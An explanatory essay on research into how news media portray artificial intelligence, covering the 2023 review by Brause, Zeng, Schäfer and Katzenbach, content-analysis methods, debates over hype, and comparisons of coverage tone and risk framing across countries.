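# Mike S. Schäfer and co-authors on how the media portray artificial intelligence

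## The 2023 review: what it examined and what it found

"Media Representations of Artificial Intelligence: Surveying the Field" is a 2023 book chapter by Saba Rebecca Brause, Jing Zeng, Mike S. Schäfer and Christian Katzenbach. It reviews existing studies that analysed how news and other media portray artificial intelligence (AI). Communication researchers had long studied press coverage of new technologies, such as nanotechnology and human genome research, and by the early 2020s enough of them had examined coverage of AI to make an overview worthwhile.

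Schäfer is professor of science communication at the University of Zurich's Department of Communication and Media Research (IKMZ). He mainly studies how science reaches the public, and climate change has long been one of his subjects. In an early book, he and Jürgen Gerhards compared German and US press coverage of human genome research. The review's findings are the joint work of four authors, with Brause as lead author and Schäfer listed third.

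The four worked together on a larger project, which IKMZ's *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* describes. It studied the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of AI in the United States, China and Germany. These are shared, publicly performed visions of a desirable future that a technology is meant to bring about, such as a government's promise that AI will make its country's factories the best in the world. Brause was a doctoral researcher at Zurich, Zeng was at Utrecht University and Katzenbach was at the University of Bremen. Swiss and German public research funders gave the project about 634,000 Swiss francs.

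The sociologist Simon Lindgren (2023) placed the chapter in the part of the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* on AI imaginaries and discourses. It comes directly after another review, by Ching-Hua Chuan, of how news frames AI. The inclusion of two overviews of related research in one volume suggests that the subject had grown quickly.

### The terms the research uses

A frame is the way a text presents an issue, stressing some aspects and leaving out others. Two reporters can get every fact right about a program that reads X-rays and still frame it differently. One may present it as a way for hospitals to save money, which is an economic frame, while the other may ask who is to blame when the program misses a tumour.

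Tone is whether a text evaluates AI positively, negatively or in a mixed way. A story that praises the X-ray program for catching cancers early has a positive tone. Tone and frame are often related, but not always. A report that chatbots will eliminate call-centre jobs has an economic frame and a negative tone.

People have standing when journalists quote or cite them as speakers with a position on the issue. For example, a chief executive whom a newspaper quotes on whether the state should regulate chatbots has standing, but an office worker whom the same article only describes using one does not. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* explains that standing matters because sources supply testimony and context and judge other people's claims.

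Researchers measure this across hundreds of articles using content analysis, in which people or software code texts or images by fixed rules. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), for example, Chuan, Tsai and Cho examined coverage in five major US papers from 2009 to 2018 and recorded its topics, its frames, and the risks and benefits it associated with AI.

Topic modelling is a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together. If "patient", "hospital" and "diagnosis" often appear in the same AI stories, the software groups those stories, and a researcher labels the group "healthcare". Automated analysis can process more text than most teams could read. The German monitoring project Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz used topic modelling on 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022), it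 reported 25 topics in six broad categories, including the economy, science, politics, and ethics and society.

A frame is how an article interprets its topic, so a topic such as "healthcare" is not quite a frame. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, make this point about a well-known study by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman, who clustered articles by word frequency and treated the clusters as frames, with names like "AI & Governance" and "AI & Healthcare". A reviewer may therefore have to compare two studies that use the word "frame" for rather different measurements.

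### Why coverage matters to the authors

On the chapter's first page, Brause and her colleagues gave their reasons for studying media coverage of AI. They argued that coverage shows which issues, actors, frames and evaluations have become attached to AI, and that it is "a critical arena where stakeholders negotiate future pathways" for the technology. Stakeholders are those with an interest in the outcome, such as companies and governments. Till Krause (2024), in *Robots and Code*, quotes this passage at the start of an article on pictures of AI in the German press.

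The claim that coverage is an indicator and the claim that it is an arena need different evidence. Content analysis is direct evidence for the first. A researcher who finds that most AI stories in a newspaper concern products and profits has learnt something about what AI meant in that newspaper. The second claim is stronger, because it implies that something is at stake in the coverage and that a company may gain by getting its view of AI into the news. Counting articles can show who took part in that contest and on what terms, but not whether a minister changed a law or an investor changed a plan because of what the papers printed.

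The authors think something is at stake in how the media portray AI because the term is so loose. It can refer to a spam filter, a driverless car or a hypothetical machine more intelligent than any human. *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the project by the Bremen media research centre ZeMKI, describes AI as having "interpretative flexibility", meaning that what the technology is for and how it fits into society depend partly on political, economic and cultural interests and on public argument. Katzenbach goes further in the University of Bremen's *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*, arguing that the ideas politicians, media representatives and campaign groups hold about AI shape how it develops and what opportunities society gives it.

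That is plausible for a technology that depends on public funding and approval. It is less obvious for the technical side of AI, where a model's abilities depend on data, computing power and engineering, regardless of news coverage. The argument is strongest where society has a real choice, such as how to regulate AI or whether to use it in schools and hospitals.

### The findings

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, gives the fullest outside account of the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He says the review covered 30 studies and treats them as research on news coverage of AI in general, but he does not give the search method, the countries or the span of years. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of newspaper headlines, Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo cite the review to show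 that research in the field uses qualitative, quantitative and computational methods.

The review's title uses the word "media", which covers more than news. Schäfer's department, IKMZ, cites the chapter in a call for conference papers, *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, when it lists news outlets, social media, public imagery and fiction as places to study communication about AI. But the results that other scholars cite from the chapter concern the news.

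First, most of the studies found a strong increase in the volume of reporting on AI. This is probably the most reliable result, though it still depends on which articles researchers count. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles from 18 popular news sites for their own study. They removed 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, 4,525 articles in which the term "AI" appeared only outside the body text, in places such as the web page's code, and 132 articles in other languages. That left 6,055, so the count would have been more than twice as high without this filtering. But such an error mostly inflates the level of coverage, and if it stays about the same from year to year, the upward trend will still be visible.

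The second result is that most studies, again with exceptions, found "largely positive evaluations" of AI in the media, as Nielsen quotes the review. This would surprise many people in the industry. Nielsen reports that computer scientists and technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Such articles do exist, but they may be the ones that people in the field remember.

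The reliability of the result depends on how each team measured tone. A human coder might judge a whole article, whereas a simple program counts approving and disapproving words. Such a program does poorly on sentences like "AI is dangerously good at finding cancer". Sanguinetti and Palomo ran several automated tools on their headlines and had to hand-code those on which the tools disagreed. "Largely positive" is best read as a tendency that many studies share, not as a percentage of articles.

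Third, according to *An Alien in the Newsroom*, the review found that business angles predominated over other areas and perspectives. Sanguinetti and Palomo explain this by saying that many journalists repeat what technology companies tell them, but they cite other research for that explanation. We can't tell from the framing alone whether AI becomes a business story because companies have good press offices, because newspapers give it to their business desks, or because selling products is a large part of what AI firms do.

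Readers are most likely to credit the review with more than its known results support when the subject is hype, meaning coverage that overstates what AI can do or soon will do. Nielsen cites the review in arguing that the press helps build up hype. The positive tone and economic framing fit that argument but don't establish it, because an article can be enthusiastic, commercial and accurate. To call an article hype, a researcher has to compare its claims with what the technology could do at the time or did later, and coding tone doesn't involve that comparison. To support the charge that journalists take industry's claims at face value, Nielsen relies on other work, including a study of UK coverage that he wrote with J. Scott Brennen and Philip Howard. His evidence that industry sources outnumber academic ones also comes from that study.

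The place of risk and dystopia in the coverage is also unclear. The project's description notes that observers accuse public debate about AI of swinging between naive hopes and dystopian fears, which fits a little awkwardly with the finding that news coverage is largely positive. Both could be true if a minority of frightening stories runs alongside a majority of cheerful ones, or if individual articles swing between hope and fear and a coder has to put each under one heading.

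According to Sanguinetti and Palomo, the review also found that researchers had concentrated on Western outlets, particularly in the United States and the United Kingdom. This is the clearest gap that later authors draw from the review. Two of its authors, Zeng and Schäfer, had already studied AI coverage in China with Chung-hong Chan. Scholars also often name the neglect of images as a gap. Krause calls the visual depiction of AI in the press underexplored, but he makes this claim himself and cites Brause and her colleagues only on why coverage matters.

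### What 30 studies can establish

A review depends on the samples and definitions of the studies it collects, but it can also compare their results across methods, which is useful in this field because the methods vary. If one team reads 60 articles closely, another runs software over several thousand, and both find a favourable tone, the result is probably not an artefact of either method.

It also makes the results hard to combine. A statement about "most studies" counts small studies the same as large ones. Ryazanov and colleagues mention three close readings that drew on between 40 and 136 articles each, and another study that drew on 9,914. They see a trade-off between large samples, which reveal broad trends but miss much of how the language works, and small ones, which capture the language but may not generalize beyond their own region or context.

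A more serious difficulty is that the studies overlap. According to the same authors, *The New York Times* is the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies. Two teams that sample the same newspaper over the same years are partly measuring the same articles, so when they agree, they confirm each other's coding more than they learn anything new about the press. Thirty studies therefore provide fewer than thirty independent observations, however careful the reviewers are.

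The choice of newspapers also limits which readers' news the findings describe. *The New York Times* charges for access, and Ryazanov and colleagues argue that the broader public tends to get its news from free websites. If those sites cover AI differently, with more celebrity stories or more alarm, research based on the quality press will have missed the difference. The positive tone and economic framing are therefore findings about a fairly narrow range of journalism, chiefly American and British and written for educated readers. They may well hold more widely, but that is hard to check from the review's material.

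Some of the larger studies pool several decades of articles, so a general statement about "the coverage" mixes recent reporting with stories about technology long out of use. The review also came out within about a year of the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and academic studies take months or years to reach print. Even in 2024, Ryazanov and colleagues observed that most studies of AI coverage predated the launch. In March 2026, ZeMKI's *New Publication about the Discursive Order of AI* (2026) announced that Schäfer and his co-authors had compared Chinese, German and US coverage from 2012 to 2024, a period that includes the first two years after the launch.

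## Content analyses of news: tone, frames and who is quoted

The claim that industry leads the news about AI comes largely from one British factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles started from an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia.

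The 60% is the share of stories prompted by industry, while the 33% is industry's share of the unique sources quoted in them. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, presents the 33% as a share of articles. But a count of unique sources leaves out how often each one appears, so it doesn't show how many articles relied on industry sources. A third of sources is also well short of a majority. The case for an "industry-led" debate therefore rests more on what prompted the stories than on who was quoted.

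Brennen and colleagues also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. A researcher's choice of newspapers can therefore determine which frame appears most common.

Nguyen and Hekman used software to study a larger sample covering a longer period, with 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* published between January 2010 and May 2021. More than half mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-crime or warfare, and disinformation. Ryazanov and colleagues cite the study for its finding that sentiment grew gradually more negative through the 2010s. AI also became a political subject, as the group of articles on AI and governance grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

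Coverage can grow more critical and still be favourable on the whole. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) cites the earlier study as evidence that English-language media before ChatGPT mostly framed AI in terms of its benefits. So the trend towards more critical coverage doesn't contradict the 2023 review's finding of a positive tone, but it suggests that the finding may become outdated.

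### The same newspapers, coded by hand and by software

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, tested how much such results depend on the method by applying both methods to the same newspapers. They chose a quality paper and a tabloid from each of four countries: *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, *The Guardian* and *The Sun*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild*, and the Swiss *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*. Their search for "artificial intelligence" in English and German found 2,594 articles published from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, 13 days before the launch of ChatGPT.

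The team defined six frames. Three of them can be for or against AI:

- Progress: AI solves practical problems, or it does concrete harm, for example to privacy.
- Economic consequences: AI brings growth and savings, or it costs jobs.
- Boon and bane: AI will save humanity or destroy it.

The other three frames are not inherently for or against AI. They are scientific and technical uncertainty (what AI can't do or what nobody yet knows), ethics and morality, and public accountability, which covers regulation and responsibility.

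Suppose an article describes a program that reads X-rays. The reporter writes that it finds tumours earlier, the manufacturer's chief executive says it will cut hospital costs, and a patients' group warns that the company could misuse the scans. A human coder would record three frames: progress (for), voiced by the journalist; economic consequences (for), voiced by a business speaker; and progress (against), voiced by an interest group. Coders dropped articles that mentioned AI without any storyline about it, such as a tip about an upcoming event, which left 1,588 articles.

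Eleven people coded the articles. Their agreement was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered this satisfactory, though trained coders sometimes saw different arguments in the same article.

With the software, people judged lists of names and words instead of articles. One program picked out names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, and two of the authors sorted these into types of actor. A second program, a topic model that also estimates sentiment, divided the articles' vocabulary into 100 topics. Two authors then matched each topic to a frame based on its 15 most characteristic words. For example, they assigned a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to economic optimism.

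The table gives the main results as percentages.

| | By hand | By software |
|---|---|---|
| **Speakers or actors** | | |
| Journalists | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| Business | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Scientists | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Politicians | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| **Frames** | | |
| Progress | 35.5 | 29.6 |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Economic consequences | 13.1 | 16.7 |

The hand coding is clearly the better guide to who speaks in the articles, because the program couldn't measure standing, meaning who gets to express a view. Journalists rarely name themselves in their own articles, so the program mostly missed them. Articles give politicians' names and titles, and the program counted them whenever they were the subject of a sentence, even if they expressed no view, as in "The chancellor flew to Beijing."

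According to the hand coding, journalists do most of the framing themselves. Business supplies about 36% of the remaining frames and scientists about 31%. The business figure is close to the one-third that Brennen and colleagues found in Britain, but scientists are much closer to business here than in that study. This doesn't show that scientists gained ground, because Brennen's team counted unique sources rather than frames. Industry's influence may also be larger than its share of speakers, since a reporter who paraphrases a company's announcement without attributing it is counted as the speaker.

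The disagreement about tone is more troubling for the review. Within both the progress and the economic frames, arguments in favour of AI clearly outnumbered arguments against it in the hand coding, but arguments against were more common in the automated coding. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software, which relied on the sentiment of word combinations without their context.

This supports the positive tone that the review reports, because the method that accounts for context found it. It is also a reason for caution about the negative trend that Nguyen and Hekman found, since they scored sentiment automatically. If newspapers ran more stories about crime and security over the decade, the scores would fall even where the stories presented AI as a remedy.

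Economic framing was less prominent than in the British results. Coders placed only 13.1% of frames under economic consequences, behind both progress and uncertainty. The results probably differ because a product launch can prompt an article about how the product makes life easier, which is a business story by its occasion but a progress story by its argument. Ethics and morality ranked last of the six frames under both methods.

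### Who is quoted, and how the article turns out

Vicsek and colleagues looked more closely at the link between sources and tone. Three graduate students coded 208 articles whose central topic was AI, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

That looks like mild support for the review, but it depends on the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the articles and stressed benefits in 58% of them. In the other two papers combined, costs predominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37. Readers of the *Post* and the *Journal* would have got rather different impressions of AI that year.

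An article's sources mattered even more than the newspaper it appeared in. The coders recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either from selling it or from developing it, including at a university. Of the articles that cited only such people, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such people.

Quoting developers probably leads some journalists to write favourable articles, but the subject may also determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a launch will call the company, and a reporter investigating a biased algorithm will look for its critics. Reporters also don't always agree with their sources. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in *The New York Times* stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Journal*. In the *Times* articles, the journalist usually raised the objections.

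Zai and colleagues found that the few politicians who spoke about AI mostly praised its progress and economic benefits. Yet in the US sample, 63% of the articles that cited politicians or government sources stressed costs. Zai and colleagues coded what each speaker argued, while the other team coded the balance of the whole article. A senator can praise American AI companies in an article that is mostly about the need to regulate them. The samples also cover different newspapers, and both contain few politicians, so I wouldn't make too much of the contrast.

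### What changed after ChatGPT

All of the coded articles discussed so far predate ChatGPT. The best evidence here on how coverage changed after its launch comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared the six months before and after the launch on the 18 free news sites they studied.

The researchers used "frame" in a sense from linguistics, where it means a type of situation with set roles. The word "warning", for example, evokes a situation in which a speaker warns someone about a topic. They used software to label these situations in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then compared how often each type occurred. Unlike a count of positive and negative words, this method shows what AI is doing in a sentence.

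Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase. The exact multiple is uncertain because the team collected the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. But Vicsek and colleagues, who used a news database to count articles in their three newspapers through 2024, also found a surge in 2023.

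The share of articles with language about danger rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. AI's role in that language changed more. Two annotators read 400 of the sentences that contained it and judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% respectively of those from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. AI also became less likely to be presented as the remedy.

Much of this fear was about specific uses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about vague threats also roughly doubled. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, did not drive the shift, since it appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before and after the launch.

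This does not by itself overturn the finding of a positive tone, because more than half of the articles after the launch contained none of the danger-related language, and the researchers did not measure praise in the same way. Vicsek and colleagues also cite an early analysis of ChatGPT coverage that found it mostly positive. However, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which draws on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American news. Risk now seems more prominent in news coverage than it was in the coverage examined by most of the studies available to the review.

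The evidence on who is quoted is weaker. Sentences that report statements became more common, as did those that mention people in leading positions. Ryazanov and colleagues infer that industry leaders and governments gained a greater role, and they suggest that ChatGPT worsened industry's dominance. However, their "leadership" category includes both chief executives and presidents, and they didn't examine who made the statements, some of which came from chatbots that reporters had begun to quote.

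### Is it hype?

Whether the press hypes AI depends a good deal on what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if it uses language that raises expectations, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and media attention is also rising. By that definition, the three newspapers they studied were not hyping AI in 2021–22, because attention had fallen since 2019 and most articles contained no hype language. When such language appeared, it often took up only a sentence or two and was connected to someone from industry with a stake in the product.

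Disappointment was more common. *The New York Times*, for example, looked back on IBM's Watson, once famous for its promise, as a lesson in technological hubris. Over half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only five raised the fear of massive job losses. Attention rose steeply after the launch of ChatGPT, which meets half of the definition, but the team did not code the language of that later coverage.

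João Magalhães and Rik Smit object to the word "hype" more generally. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. They found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to transform society but nobody knows whether for better or worse. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, comparisons that a company would be unlikely to use in advertising its product.

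Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" instead. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists take part as well as report on it. This explains how an article can present AI as both alarming and impressive, which a single score for tone would miss.

Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026), in *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, analysed 104 news items from *Folha* and *O Globo*, another large Brazilian daily, and judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion. This is hard to reconcile with the other account of *Folha*'s coverage, as an argument among many parties, unless the samples differ a great deal.

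The disagreement with those who see hype is also only partial. Nielsen argues that journalists often take industry's claims at face value. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Both think the coverage helps the companies, but they differ on whether it does so by exaggerating the benefits or by making opposition seem pointless. On a broad definition, saying that AI will change everything and cannot be stopped is also hype, because it is a large claim about what AI will do.

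Some scholars want such a broad definition. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin argue that hype is more than puffery because it organises attention, resources and meaning in and around journalism. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats it as a pervasive system that also involves digital platforms and the prestige of technical experts. This definition can include sober articles that form part of a wave of attention benefiting AI companies. But it also makes it difficult to say what coverage without hype would look like, and so what evidence would count against a charge of hype.

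The most relevant evidence on the usual charge that news coverage exaggerates AI is still the British finding that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand. Exaggeration has more to do with this lack of scrutiny than with tone, though claims that journalists didn't check may still be true.

Sober coverage of AI can be wrong too. Vicsek and colleagues quote a *Wall Street Journal* article from 29 June 2022 as an example of disappointment. In it, researchers said it was time to reset expectations of AI, five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. None of these teams checked the claims in the news articles they studied against what AI could do.

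## Comparisons between countries

Almost all of these newspapers are American or European, and the studies in the 2023 review have the same imbalance. A favourable tone and a focus on business could therefore be features of the Western press rather than of AI news in general. China is a good place to test this, because its government plans to make the country a global AI power and controls much of its media.

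### WeChat and the *People's Daily*

In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2020), Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, with articles on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. They expected WeChat to challenge the official account of AI because, according to theories of counter-publics, people whose views are excluded from the main arena of debate will look for somewhere else to express them.

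The researchers collected 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 and sorted them using topic modelling. They grouped the topics into frames, so an article could be 70% economic and 20% political. They measured tone by dividing the number of positive words in an article by the number of negative words plus one, which avoids dividing by zero. An article with 30 positive words and 9 negative ones would score 3.

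Discussion of AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to coverage in the official *People's Daily Online*. Zeng and colleagues found that technology companies and government agencies dominated the WeChat discussion, which was mostly about AI's economic potential. Evaluations were strongly positive and there was little critical debate. The model showed no prevalent topic on AI's social and ethical side in *People's Daily Online*, but it did show some such discussion on WeChat.

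The prominence of companies suggests that state control only partly explains the positive tone. Firms that sell AI have their own reasons to praise it, and British newspapers gave industry a large role without instructions from a ruling party. But commercial and state influence are hard to separate in China, where technology firms depend on government policy and censors remove posts. The optimism on WeChat could reflect commercial enthusiasm, caution about contradicting the government, or the deletion of critical posts.

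The sample also favours organised voices, because it consists of articles from WeChat's public accounts and leaves out private chats. Most of the articles read like news stories or long blog posts. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, studied 20,037 posts about AI ethics by institutions and ordinary users on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions stressed compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and made particular use of satire. The platform, period and subject all differ from those of the WeChat study, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that the earlier agreement was mainly among people and organisations that publish articles.

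Critics are also absent from AI news outside China. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) cites several earlier studies, including the Chinese one, that all found civil society groups rarely appear in such news. None of the studies it covers found a particularly negative portrayal of AI.

### Imaginaries and how they differ from frames

Schäfer and Zeng's later work on China is part of the three-country project on sociotechnical imaginaries. In *Imaginaries of AI*, the companion chapter to the review, Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer explain that the concept suits AI because AI still seems to be taking shape, both as a technology and in the public mind.

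Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, defines an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that people share and promote in public. The vision must also be "institutionally stabilized", meaning that institutions build it into what they do. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim used the concept to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and associated it with state powers such as choosing development priorities and allocating funds. Later researchers, including Katzenbach, extended it to companies and campaign groups.

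In *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) explains that frames are mainly about communication, whereas an imaginary also includes state action, corporate strategy and the development of the technology itself. For example, if a newspaper reports that AI will rescue rural hospitals, it is using a frame. That frame becomes part of an imaginary if the health ministry funds diagnostic software, hospitals reorganise their work around it, and officials keep presenting the result as the country's future.

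This breadth makes an imaginary hard to measure. Richter acknowledges that many scholars consider the concept underdeveloped in its "empirical operationalisation", the step from a definition to something a researcher can observe. It isn't clear how many people have to share a vision, or how much funding it has to attract, before it counts as an imaginary.

The project studied imaginaries, which are publicly constructed visions of desirable or undesirable futures. Researchers can code a text for who promotes the vision, which kind of AI it involves and who is supposed to benefit. But a newspaper article doesn't show whether anyone acted on the vision, so an imaginary found only in newspapers is close to a frame about the future.

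### What the project found in the United States, China and Germany

Brause, Heng Yang, Schäfer and Zeng applied this approach to healthcare in a paper for the conference panel *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries* (Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). They ran a separate topic model for each country, using articles published between 2012 and 2021 in five of its leading newspapers. Each model produced one healthcare topic, which they analysed for its visions of the future.

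American, German and Chinese newspapers all presented AI as a way to improve healthcare. The American and German papers described a future with better care for individual patients, while the Chinese papers described a system that could treat more people and offer the same standard of care across the country. American and Chinese newspapers also presented a second vision, in which AI helps manage epidemics. The American version focused on patients and hospitals, and the Chinese version on crowds and control from above.

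Technology companies and their staff helped construct all five visions. Civil society speakers contributed only in the American and German newspapers, and government speakers only in the Chinese ones. The finding that industry is prominent therefore also holds outside the West, at least for healthcare.

The team relates the differences to each country's institutions. For example, China's health system is largely under state control, while the American one is more private. They also suggest that Germany's traditional caution about new technology may explain why its newspapers had only one vision. This explanation is less convincing, since that vision was hopeful too. The German topic model may also have put articles about AI and the pandemic under a different heading.

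The project also included 40 interviews from 2022 and 2023 with people in industry, government, universities, the media and advocacy groups. A race for AI came up in all three countries, along with a fear of losing it:

- In the United States, the race was about keeping global dominance, and industry opposed European-style regulation as a handicap.
- In Germany, it was about European sovereignty. Government and advocacy groups hoped to compete through well-regulated innovation, while industry wanted looser rules and more cooperation.
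- In China, interviewees described a superpower that kept stumbling, partly because it depended on foreign chips.

Academics and advocacy groups in the United States and Germany also promoted a more modest view of AI as a tool under human control. Chinese interviewees saw AI as a solution to problems from crime to inequality, but they complained that their technology industry sought quick returns and neglected basic research.

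Chinese experts who spoke anonymously were much more critical than the cheerful public discussion on WeChat had been a few years earlier. Richter found a similar gap inside one American company, where a speechwriter described a "vision of AI everywhere", while a colleague said privately that the industry's talk of a higher purpose was "a running joke" among critics. News coverage in either country is therefore poor evidence of what people in the industry believe.

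The comparison has less evidence from China. The researchers did not interview advocacy groups there, and the journalists they approached declined interviews. Some of the pessimism may also be out of date, since interviewees often cited ChatGPT as something China had not matched, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not launch its R1 model until January 2025.

### Is the tone different outside the West?

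In *The Many Morals of AI*, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman compared 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles from January 2022 to early September 2024, of which 8,924 were actually about AI. They used 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region as a comparison group.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then generated a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced that moral to a few keywords. For example, the moral of a story about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice might be that people should check new tools before trusting them, with "caution" and "responsibility" as its keywords. The keywords for North American articles were more likely than those for other articles to include words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation", and less likely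 to include "progress" or "cooperation". The two models' rankings of the keywords agreed moderately at best, but human readers judged most of the keywords from both models to be relevant.

About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% in the other three regions. The paper's regression coefficients imply that about a quarter of the North American articles were positive, against just over half in the Chinese outlets and almost 60% in the Indian and Middle Eastern ones. By this measure, the review's "largely positive" finding holds in every region studied except North America, where researchers had done much of the work behind it.

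Vicsek and colleagues coded three of the four North American newspapers for 2021–22 and found that more articles stressed benefits than costs. The two sets of figures don't form a trend, because people coded costs and benefits in one and a language model judged tone in the other. But they fit the evidence that coverage became more critical after the launch of ChatGPT.

Piper and Pearman argue that North American news is more negative in general, not especially about AI. In the comparison group, 41% of North American articles were negative, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. When they compared AI articles of the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15 percentage points to 5.

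The study is good evidence that North American coverage is more critical but weaker evidence about why. The researchers rated tone with a prompt, printed in the paper, about whether a story represents AI positively, negatively or neutrally. An article that represents AI negatively is likely to have a cautionary moral, so comparing only articles of the same tone removes much of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to detect. If they used the same prompt on the comparison articles, which are not about AI, it is also unclear what the 41% measures.

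Other comparisons found a difference in the same direction. Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) analysed coverage in 12 countries across the Global North and Global South, broadly the world's richer and poorer countries. Piper and Pearman cite this study as finding that North American news was more negative than news from other regions. Ittefaq's team used older computational methods, so the use of language models is unlikely to explain the agreement.

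More recently, Carma, a company that sells media analysis, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and classed 57% of the coverage as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. European media were cautious, while media in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development. Chief executives were the most visible group of commentators and the most consistently positive. An academic study, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), also found mostly positive coverage, with business and corporate technology among the main topics.

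In the three-newspaper comparison described by the University of Manchester, Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, as the American and Dutch papers did, so dividing coverage into a worried North and a hopeful South would be too simple. Piper and Pearman's sample includes no outlets from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, so their results can't show whether *Folha* is an exception.

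### Which risks the news stresses

Newspapers in two countries can be equally critical of AI but report different concerns. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a database of online news to collect 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to summarise the harms each article mentioned and sort them into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

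The order of concerns was similar around the world. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that mentioned harms. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over AI, in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. Societal risks were the most common in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Existential risks were somewhat more common in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%), so a greater focus on them doesn't explain the cautious tone of North American news.

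All these percentages are shares of articles that already mention a harm. They show which harms those articles mention but not how common such articles are, so a region with few critical articles could have the same profile as one with many. The software was also unreliable for some types of risk, so the team reported only the six categories in which the software found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified.

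In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers used a different list of risks, which the software applied much more accurately. For three of these risks, the table gives the percentage of harm-related articles in each of six countries that mentioned the risk. An article could mention more than one risk.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
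|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The team suggests that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain the attention to discrimination in South Africa and Israel. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

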